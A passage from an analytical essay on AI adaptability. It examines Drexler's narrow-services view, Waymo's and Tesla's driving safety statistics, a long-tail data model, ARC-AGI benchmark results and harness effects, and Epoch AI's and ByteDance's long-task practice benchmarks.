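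These failures damage Drexler's view less than they may seem to. Building a greenhouse controller takes no original research. Someone has to gather data, apply a known training method, test the result and fix what breaks, and agents did much better at engineering than at open-ended research. A workshop of today's agents might therefore build many ordinary services, with people checking its reports, but it would struggle with jobs that needed a method nobody had invented.

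However, the agents in all these studies were general-purpose models, which are currently the best candidates for building narrow services. The studies support the idea of an automated workshop, but they don't show that specialists could do the work in it.

### Delay, gaps and unnoticed needs

An automated workshop could still be too slow. Tomato plants can die in a few days, so a controller that takes a year to arrive would not save them.

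In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three researchers discussed how fast the cycle could become. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten said that the programming company Cursor evaluates a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. The three expected the time between new models to fall from about three months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

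O'Neill said, however, that after hundreds of small updates for a single customer, common training methods make a model lose abilities it learned earlier. Drexler's approach can avoid this because the workshop can build a separate model for the greenhouse and leave the bookkeeping model unchanged.

Faster development doesn't help when the evidence is slow to arrive. If growing a crop is the only way to test a watering plan, developers have to wait for the crop, and so does any other learner. A system that encounters something new during an emergency has to cope with it, or at least stop safely, before its developers can respond.

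Other problems go unnoticed because no single specialist has all the relevant information. Suppose a vent jams open, so the greenhouse controller turns the heating up every night and the bookkeeper files a series of record gas bills. The controller doesn't receive the bills and the bookkeeper has no information about vents, so the nursery loses money even though each does its own job correctly. The number of pairs in which this can happen grows much faster than the number of specialists. Three specialists form 3 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950.

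Drexler expects higher-level services to coordinate the lower ones, as they do in ordinary software. He also notes that a service with a narrow task can have broad knowledge, so the bookkeeper could have learned that a high gas bill sometimes means a jammed vent. This is a good answer for problems that somebody anticipated, but for the rest, the coordinator has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of problem and decide which specialists to involve. A coordinator that could do this reliably would have much of the flexibility that specialists and their developers were supposed to make unnecessary.

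Somebody also has to notice that a new service is needed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that deciding what we want would be the last part of the work left to people. He said that companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Beren Millidge thought the hard part for an AI that improved itself would be to keep setting goals, pursuing them and judging the results for a long time without going off course.

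Automatic monitoring can detect some problems. If yields fall in fifty greenhouses in the same week, an alarm can alert the workshop before the owners complain. But an alarm responds only to what someone has chosen to measure. If the workshop tracks only the weight of the crop, it may breed heavier tomatoes without noticing that they have become tasteless.

Drexler can answer that customers will complain about the taste, and that listening to them is part of the service. He treats human guidance as an ordinary part of developing an application, so he wouldn't regard the need for it as a failure. Relying on such guidance works well when people know they have a problem, but less well for a slow decline in the soil that no customer has noticed, because nobody will ask for a service to deal with it.

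## How far engineering has taken driving

Driving on public roads has been the longest test of the idea that developers and their product can adapt together, and it is the best-documented attempt to engineer one broad skill. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and its engineers have since kept finding situations the cars handle badly and changing the software to fix them. The cars now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities with nobody at the wheel.

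### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van parked in a narrow street while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The car first has to detect both. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars use cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) to measure the shape of their surroundings, and radar to track the speed of objects, even through fog or heavy rain. Each car also carries a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand, which frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

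Perception software turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, here a stationary van and an approaching cyclist 40 metres away. Prediction software estimates what each will do next. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but might swerve round a pothole. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, which probably means waiting behind the van until the cyclist has passed. The car repeats this many times a second.

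Waymo used to have a separate model for each small job, such as detecting pedestrians or detecting that a light had turned green. These became too hard to maintain as the service grew, so Waymo moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer design. A fast model combines the sensor readings, while a slower one, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower model can prompt the car to turn around even when there is room to pass. Both models feed a program that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate safety program checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

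Driving is a less pure example of a narrow method than it used to be. Waymo still collects data and builds simulators specifically for driving, but its cars also draw on Gemini, a model trained on a vast range of other material. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the cars' skill comes from Gemini.

Waymo uses a simulator to test rare events, such as another driver cutting across three lanes of a freeway. The other cars in the simulator react to the taxi, so if it brakes, the car behind it brakes too. In a replayed recording, the traffic would do the same thing whatever the taxi did. Waymo also trains the driving software in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Another model, called the critic, flags bad driving in the simulator and on real roads. Waymo then generates examples of better behaviour, retrains the software on them, tests the result in simulation, and sends it to the cars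 after a safety review.

Waymo calls this continuous learning, and the company does learn continuously. The cars' maps update all the time, but their driving skills improve only when Waymo releases new software, so the car itself is a non-adaptive system.

When the software can't make sense of a scene, it can also send the camera views to a remote Waymo employee with a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and use the answer to plan its own path. In these cases, the employee does the adapting. This works well when cars get stuck one at a time. But when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that some sat waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

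### One network from camera to wheel

Some of Waymo's rivals want to replace most of this machinery with a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla uses only cameras. Developers can train such a network to match the steering in recordings of human drivers, without labeling objects such as cyclists.

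An end-to-end network can use information that engineers didn't think of. A pedestrian who glances over her shoulder may be about to cross, but if the perception software reports only her position and speed, the planning software can't take the glance into account. An end-to-end network can learn to use the glance if glances helped it predict the right steering in training. But engineers have trouble finding out why such a network steered as it did, or catching a bad plan before the car carries it out.

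Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems but they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. In Waymo's own design, training corrections pass through the whole system, as in an end-to-end network, but the system also produces a readable description of objects and lanes for the safety program to check. Axios notes that Waymo's preferred standards favour a company with its head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

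Tesla's growth is some evidence that they will. The company began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By late July 2026 it had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor, and by early September over a million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000 miles, when Waymo's most recent published average was 3.9 million (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla announced in December that it had reached the same total, but it was unclear whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

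Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system, which needs a person to watch it, is a "false summit" on the way to full autonomy. Tesla took roughly that route and now has cars on the road with nobody watching them, which counts against Waymo's claim. However, those cars have driven too little to show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

### Why the last surprises cost the most

Whatever the design, developers have to deal with the long tail of rare situations. A simple model shows why this is so expensive. Suppose situations on the road are ranked from most common to rarest, and the probability of the *k*-th is proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, the tenth situation is 100 times less likely than the most common one, and the hundredth is 10,000 times less likely.

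After *n* observations, a car will have met most situations whose probability is above 1/*n*, and few of the others. Probabilities fall to about 1/*n* at a rank proportional to *n*^(1/*a*), so the unseen situations are roughly those beyond that rank. The total probability of everything beyond rank *K* is proportional to *K*^(−(*a* − 1)). Substituting *n*^(1/*a*) for *K* gives:

chance that the next situation is new ∝ *n*^(−(*a* − 1)/*a*)

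If *a* is 2, the chance falls with the square root of *n*. After 10,000 observations, about one situation in 145 is new, and after a million, about one in 1,450. Ten times fewer surprises therefore take a hundred times more data. The result depends heavily on *a*:

| Value of *a* | Extra data needed for ten times fewer surprises |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 32 times |
| 2 | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times |
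| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times |

There is no agreed value of *a* for real roads. It depends partly on how finely one divides situations, for example whether a child chasing a ball counts as the same situation as a child chasing a dog. The model also assumes that the situations never change, but cities keep getting new road layouts and kinds of vehicle.

A large fleet encounters rare situations much faster than a person could. Waymo equates 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles each. A typical driver would therefore encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drive 3.9 million miles a week, so they encounter such an event about four times a week.

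A car may still respond correctly to a new situation, though, such as by stopping for an unforeseen carnival float. Software that handles nine out of ten new situations correctly has a tenth as many failures as software that handles none of them. When *a* is 2, achieving the same reduction through more data alone would take a hundred times as much. Even a modest ability to generalize therefore greatly reduces the data needed, and Waymo could hardly have got this far if its cars only repeated stored responses to familiar situations.

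### What 270 million miles can prove

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. American traffic at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate, the chance of their completing *m* miles without a death would be *e*^(−*rm*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. This chance drops to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

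Lambert puts Waymo's total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so at its usual pace the company would have passed RAND's figure about a week later. But that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Allowing for one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles for a fleet as safe as human drivers, or more than 40 years at Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week.

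Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much better. Waymo compared its record in five metropolitan areas with that of human drivers and found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, or 841 fewer, whoever was at fault. This implies that its cars were in about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,026. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

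Waymo made this comparison itself, and it decides where and when its cars drive. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 38 in ten million. Ten million driverless miles by Tesla would therefore be enough to detect a large difference in injury crashes, but far too few to reveal much about deaths.

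### Cars in the construction zone

A driving system can perform well on average and still be dangerous in particular situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

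Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driving on freeways nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later in November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

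The cars were also failing in construction zones, which are common and which any engineer would prepare for. These were new cases of a known problem, with the cones and barriers in a different arrangement, so the cars were failing at local generalization, the least demanding kind on Chollet's scale.

The cars also share their software, including its mistakes. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo corrected the software and later recalled the old version. Waymo (2023) had described its updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". Being able to update every car is an advantage over human drivers, but any car in the fleet can repeat a mistake until developers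 have prepared a correction.

### Opening a new city

The work needed to start service in a new city is the closest thing to a measure of adaptation in driving. Waymo usually begins with detailed mapping and data collection by human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025). It then tests the cars with a person on board and opens the service to a limited group before opening it to everyone. In recent launches, Waymo employees have been the first to ride without a driver.

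Waymo compares the car's driving with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities. If it finds any that matter, it refines the software, tests the new version and releases it. The company's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) reports that these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city".

Recent launches give a rough idea of how long it takes to bring driverless rides to a new city. Supervised tests in San Diego began in early 2025, according to SanDiegoVille (2025). Waymo (2025) announced that it would arrive in Denver that autumn, and in November Waymo (2025) announced that its cars would reach Tampa within days. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) reports that all three cities got their first public riders in September 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* also describes the company's plans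 for Munich.

| City | Work began | First public riders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | early 2025 | September 2026 | about 20 months |
| Denver | autumn 2025 | September 2026 | about a year |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | about 10 months |
| Munich | autumn 2026 | late 2027 (planned) | about a year |

Waymo works on many cities at once. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) reports that Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day. So each city probably takes much less engineering work than it did in the early years.

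These months are a poor measure of how much the software has to learn. Waymo also needs time to set up depots, obtain vehicles and win the goodwill of local officials, and part of the testing only confirms that the car can already drive there. The months also exclude earlier testing elsewhere. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, Waymo's coldest city before Denver, gets less than five. Before going to Denver, Waymo had spent years testing in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo began driving in Minneapolis in the same month as its Tampa project (Waymo, 2025), but Minneapolis was not among the September openings, perhaps because of its winters.

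Smaller changes also need preparation. In August 2026 Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone, but it still had to do separate driverless testing on freeways there. When the company began putting its system into a new Hyundai model, it went back to having a specialist in the car.

A better test would be to take a car to an unfamiliar city without any local data, count its mistakes on the first day, and record how quickly they became rarer and who had to do the work of reducing them. Waymo's remark about peculiarities covers only part of this. After ten cities, most local oddities will already have turned up somewhere, so we would expect fewer surprises from wider coverage alone. When a new one turns up, Waymo's engineers refine the software. In this respect Tampa resembles the greenhouse update, although the updates seem to be getting smaller.

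### The teenager's head start

The driving record supports the view that patient engineering is enough, even for a difficult real-world task. Waymo's cars can't improve their own driving skills on the road, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

Yann LeCun draws a different lesson from driving. In July 2026 he argued that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice and no car does. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. Chollet said in his interview with Fridman that a person needs 20 or 30 hours of practice, which would make the ratio of hours more than 400,000 to one.

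Chollet added the important qualification that this was "given the knowledge they've already accumulated". Fridman pointed out that teenagers have spent years watching other people drive, sitting in cars and seeing films about them. They have also learned how balls roll and what dogs do. Sixteen years of waking life come to about 80,000 hours, and counting them all lowers the ratio to roughly 130 to one.

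Even that comparison understates how efficiently the car learns, because its results are much better than a teenager's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about a fifth of the average driver's, and new drivers do considerably worse than average. In the long-tail model with *a* at 2, a developer who accepted ten times as many failures would need only a hundredth of the data, which would remove nearly all of the remaining gap. This calculation is very rough, but it shows that the number of miles isn't good evidence that cars learn inefficiently. Most of those miles were also taxi rides, and Waymo had a working driverless service long before it had driven them all.

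LeCun's argument still holds for the kind of experience, but not for the amount. Nobody planned the teenager's childhood as preparation for driving, and it also helps with cooking, football and running a greenhouse. Waymo's engineers collected their data and built their simulator specifically for driving, and most of that work would not help anyone build a system that does bookkeeping.

Chollet's answer to Fridman was about a smaller step. Someone who has learned to drive in Silicon Valley can rent a car in Tokyo and set off at once, even though the traffic is on the other side, the signs are different and the roads are narrower. Waymo also plans to operate in Tokyo, but it usually maps and tests first. Part of the difference is that Waymo has to meet a higher standard before it starts. Tourists make mistakes in their first few days, and rental firms don't ask them to prove they are safer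 than local drivers.

If general experience gives teenagers their advantage, developers may be able to give cars something similar. Waymo is trying to do this with Gemini. If LeCun is right, then as general models improve, cars built on them should need less driving data to reach the same standard. Tesla's rapid growth would fit this prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Tesla also had years of footage from its customers' cars.

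### One task and thousands

Driving has been extremely expensive to automate. Built In reports that Waymo's latest funding round alone raised $16 billion. That figure is a misleading basis for estimating the cost of a product that joins a thousand tasks, partly because a lot of the money pays for cars and expansion rather than for learning to drive. Multiplying it by a thousand gives $16 trillion, which would make the joined product look absurd.

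Most tasks also tolerate more errors than driving does. A car that makes a serious mistake at one junction in a thousand is unusable, but a bookkeeping program that misfiles one invoice in a thousand may still be useful, and someone can correct the mistake the next day. By the long-tail formula with *a* = 2, a task that tolerates a hundred times as many failures needs one ten-thousandth as much data. Most tasks also don't require a machine to react within a fraction of a second.

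In other ways driving is unusually well suited to this approach. Traffic laws are public, a crash is clearly a failure, and the cars collect new data while they earn money. Cities all over the world want the same service, so a company can spread the cost over a huge number of customers. The rare jobs that worry Dwarkesh Patel, such as reading one laboratory's slides, have few of these advantages. Automating another task could therefore cost more or less than automating driving.

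The cost of a thousand tasks depends mostly on how much cheaper later tasks become once a company has paid for the first. If the first costs $10 billion and nothing carries over, a thousand tasks cost $10 trillion. If shared models, simulators and testing tools cut the cost of each later task to 1% of the first, the total is only about $110 billion. New cities became easier for Waymo after the first few, but Tampa and Phoenix are two places to do the same job. The move to a Hyundai is a slightly different kind of change, but the car still drives on the same sort of streets under the same laws.

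## How well present models handle unfamiliar tasks

Waymo has spent 17 years preparing its cars for one task, so their record is weak evidence of how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. To measure that, researchers have to invent new tasks and hide them from developers until the test. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize foundation now runs.

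### Puzzles made of coloured grids

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 usually begins with three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape or to reflect every shape across a red line. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that each puzzle follows its own logic, so solving one shouldn't reveal how to solve the next. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as counting. Chollet's measure requires the people and machines being compared to start with similar knowledge, which is otherwise hard to arrange, and these puzzles make it easier.

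*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, while the average test-taker solved 60%. The foundation's claim that people can solve every puzzle is therefore true only of people as a group.

In the foundation's 2025 contest, which limited entrants' computing power, the best program solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Commercial models solved more but cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% for $0.81 a puzzle, and 54% for $31 a puzzle when the company Poetiq added software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

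In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues reviewed these results and concluded that the leading models' performance depended on "knowledge coverage". A model could solve a problem somewhat unlike any in its training, but only if the training had covered the broader subject. They thought AI could already automate a kind of task reliably, with no new science, if the training data covered the subject well and the answers could be checked. They argued that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

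Knowledge may be helping models with ARC too. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think was given the puzzles as plain lists of numbers, with no mention of ARC or its colours. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, so it had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. The foundation keeps its test puzzles secret to prevent memorisation, but training on the public puzzles can still prepare a model for them if the two sets are similar enough.

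This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect. Some puzzles require very little such knowledge. CompressARC, a program with only 76,000 weights, starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winners reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but they needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles for training.

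The contest results of 4 December 2026 were far better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the Grand Prize. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

These programs work out a new rule from a few examples, without help from their developers during the test. If each rule counts as a new task, the programs are adapting. But the format has been public since 2019, so entrants have had years to prepare for it. On Chollet's scale, this is at most broad generalization within the domain of grid puzzles.

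### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information it needs at the start. The third version of the test is closer to the situation of a new greenhouse worker, who has to find that information. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of hand-designed, turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and apply what it learns to harder levels.

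In a hypothetical game, pressing a key moves a small square. After a few presses, the player might notice that the square stops at grey cells and changes colour when it crosses a blue one. She might then guess that the square must match a gate's colour to pass through it.

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people. An agent that works out the gate in 20 moves scores higher than one that takes 2,000, so a score of 1% doesn't mean a model finished 1% of the levels. But thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can use a lot of computation to save a few moves.

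The leading models scored 0.26% when the test came out in March 2026, and they had hardly improved two months later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays alongside the models' written reasoning. In one common failure, a model understood the effect of a single move but misunderstood the game as a whole. In the imagined game, a model might learn that blue cells change the square's colour and then conclude that the aim is to visit every blue cell.

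Then the scores rose very quickly.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | |

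ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In May, the models had been bad at this.

The rise could reflect better adaptation, better preparation, or both. Developers had known since March what sort of games the test contained, and could have trained their models on similar ones. But even if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of small invented games, Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each hidden game for itself, much as DeepMind's AdA did in its simulated worlds. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can adapt in small games with fixed rules, but much weaker evidence that it can adapt in a greenhouse.

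Scores from the day a new version of ARC-AGI comes out are less open to this doubt, because developers have had little time to prepare. Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system performed much worse on each new version than on the one before. Early in 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models solved 93% of ARC-AGI-1 but 68.8% of ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues took the drops as a sign of fundamental limits in how AI systems combine ideas. The scores since September make that hard to believe, but we would also expect drops if preparation explained part of each high score. Because the newer versions are harder too, we can't tell from the drops how large that part was. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about creating new ideas, in early 2027, and the first scores on it may be more informative than later ones.

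### What the two harnesses keep

Astra's two scores come from the same model with the same weights. The difference lies in the harness, the software around the model.

Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. Its weights stay frozen, so whatever it works out on move 10 is available on move 200 only if the harness passes it on. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The adapted version, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the software condenses it.

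Suppose Astra discovers the effect of the blue cells on move 10 but records only where the gate is. With the standard harness, it may later have to use more actions to rediscover the effect. With the adapter, it can reuse its earlier reasoning.

Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Among the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, those with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

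The headline of Constantin's article goes too far, though. Keeping a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is useful, and the score on the standard harness also rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. The article is right that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is unfair, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

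### Is a harness bought skill?

Developers can write their own knowledge of a task into a harness, so a harness can be a way to "buy" skill in Chollet's sense. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that ARC Prize tested a harness built around particular public games, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using it.

People sometimes disagree about whether a harness is specific to a benchmark. The company Symbolica published a harness soon after ARC-AGI-3 came out. In the forum discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed Symbolica's statement that it wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

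A practical test of whether software gives a model ready-made skill is whether it would help with a game its developers had never imagined. A list of tricks for known games would not help, but a complete record of past moves would. By this test, the adapter mostly does not provide ready-made skill. It keeps and condenses the conversation, which is useful in any long task but leaves the learning to the model.

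Other results also suggest that specialised software matters less than one might think. Schema, a harness built for these games, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its results are evidence that a model can learn a new game without changes to its weights. Strands Agents, which makes tools for building agents, describes a simpler design that logs a game's history and retrieves only the relevant parts. It scores about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using roughly a fifth of the tokens. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with much the same idea, letting a model search its complete history with code. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, had won an earlier round with a deliberately plain harness. The team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and the ability to process images, and that hand-made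 tools had made results worse.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the clearest case, a contest entry that runs an openly available language model without internet access. In each game, the agent tests its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and his best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. One of his chosen entries switched partway through to weights trained by reinforcement learning, so some of the skill at exploring may come from training on related play, but the agent still had to learn the rules of each hidden game by playing it.

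In all these cases, the model and its harness adapt as one system. Judging them together seems fair, since the nursery owner would buy both.

### Practice at a board game

ARC's games are short, and an agent that has finished one moves on to the next. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench to test whether models get better at a long, complicated task by repeating it. Models replay the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision isn't much of a handicap.

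The models received the rulebook, a list of cards and a map, and could take notes. They played either 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment.

In July 2026, no model improved with practice. Newer models scored somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck during the game. The deck represents both the player's health and the time left in the day, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, because they often chased objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that cause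 fatigue. They also tried few decks, although the best may allow twice the score of the worst.

The models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, but they still did far worse than the expert. A later, more detailed guide helped more. So the models were bad at finding a good strategy, and at first they were also bad at following one.

This was good evidence that the leading models of July did not adapt to this sort of task. But the setup may have made them look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes an outside audit, which found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

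By autumn the scores were very different. Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the researchers, summarises a 7 October update in which GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting a single overpowered card that bypasses much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played this card without using it to full effect. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although the best human player in its study had also relied on it.

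Exploiting the card was a legitimate way to win, and it took some insight. But a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra learned from practice, because it might have identified the card when it first read the list.

To separate the two, Epoch AI also runs each model for only two playthroughs, telling it to score as highly as it can straight away, and subtracts that score from the score after ten playthroughs. A model that gets 9 objectives with two playthroughs and 12 with ten has gained 3 from practice. In July the differences were close to zero or negative. By October most frontier models were gaining 2 or 3 objectives, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one version of the experiment. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the first models to gain a lot from practice were Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Neon.

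The gains, rather than Astra's perfect scores, show that scores now rise with practice. These gains are also more direct evidence against calling the newest models non-adaptive than a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is. If a company had trained its model on Earthborne Rangers beforehand, the model would probably start well and improve little, so such training is a poor explanation for a large improvement.

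The comparison with people is rougher. Epoch AI recruited 15 participants from its researchers' networks, and two dropped out. A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each person's early and late playthroughs. The participants knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count. If they took those less seriously, the method overstates how much people learned, although Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

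### Twelve hours on one job

A team at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, reported a lot of learning in the same month that Epoch AI reported none, and both studies tested two of the same models. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science, mathematics, office work and games. An agent has at least 12 hours for each task, and the tasks take human experts 57 hours on average. The agent can test its own work any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden checks and returns a score or a list of faults.

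Between the second hour and the twelfth, the average score of Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 to 51.3 and that of GPT-5.5 from 36.8 to 48.4. The averages follow a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score so far after *t* hours, *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and *β* sets how steep the climb is. With an invented ceiling of 60, a halfway time of two hours and a *β* of 1, an agent scores 30 after two hours, 40 after four and 51 after twelve, then gains only four more points in the next twelve hours.

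The team explains the curve by supposing that each part of a task an agent solves makes related parts easier, until few parts are left. This is plausible, but the fit is weak evidence for it, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The curve also describes only the average. On a single task, scores often stay flat for hours and then jump. In one run, an agent trying to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them noticeably raised its best score, taking it from 42.8 to 67.0.

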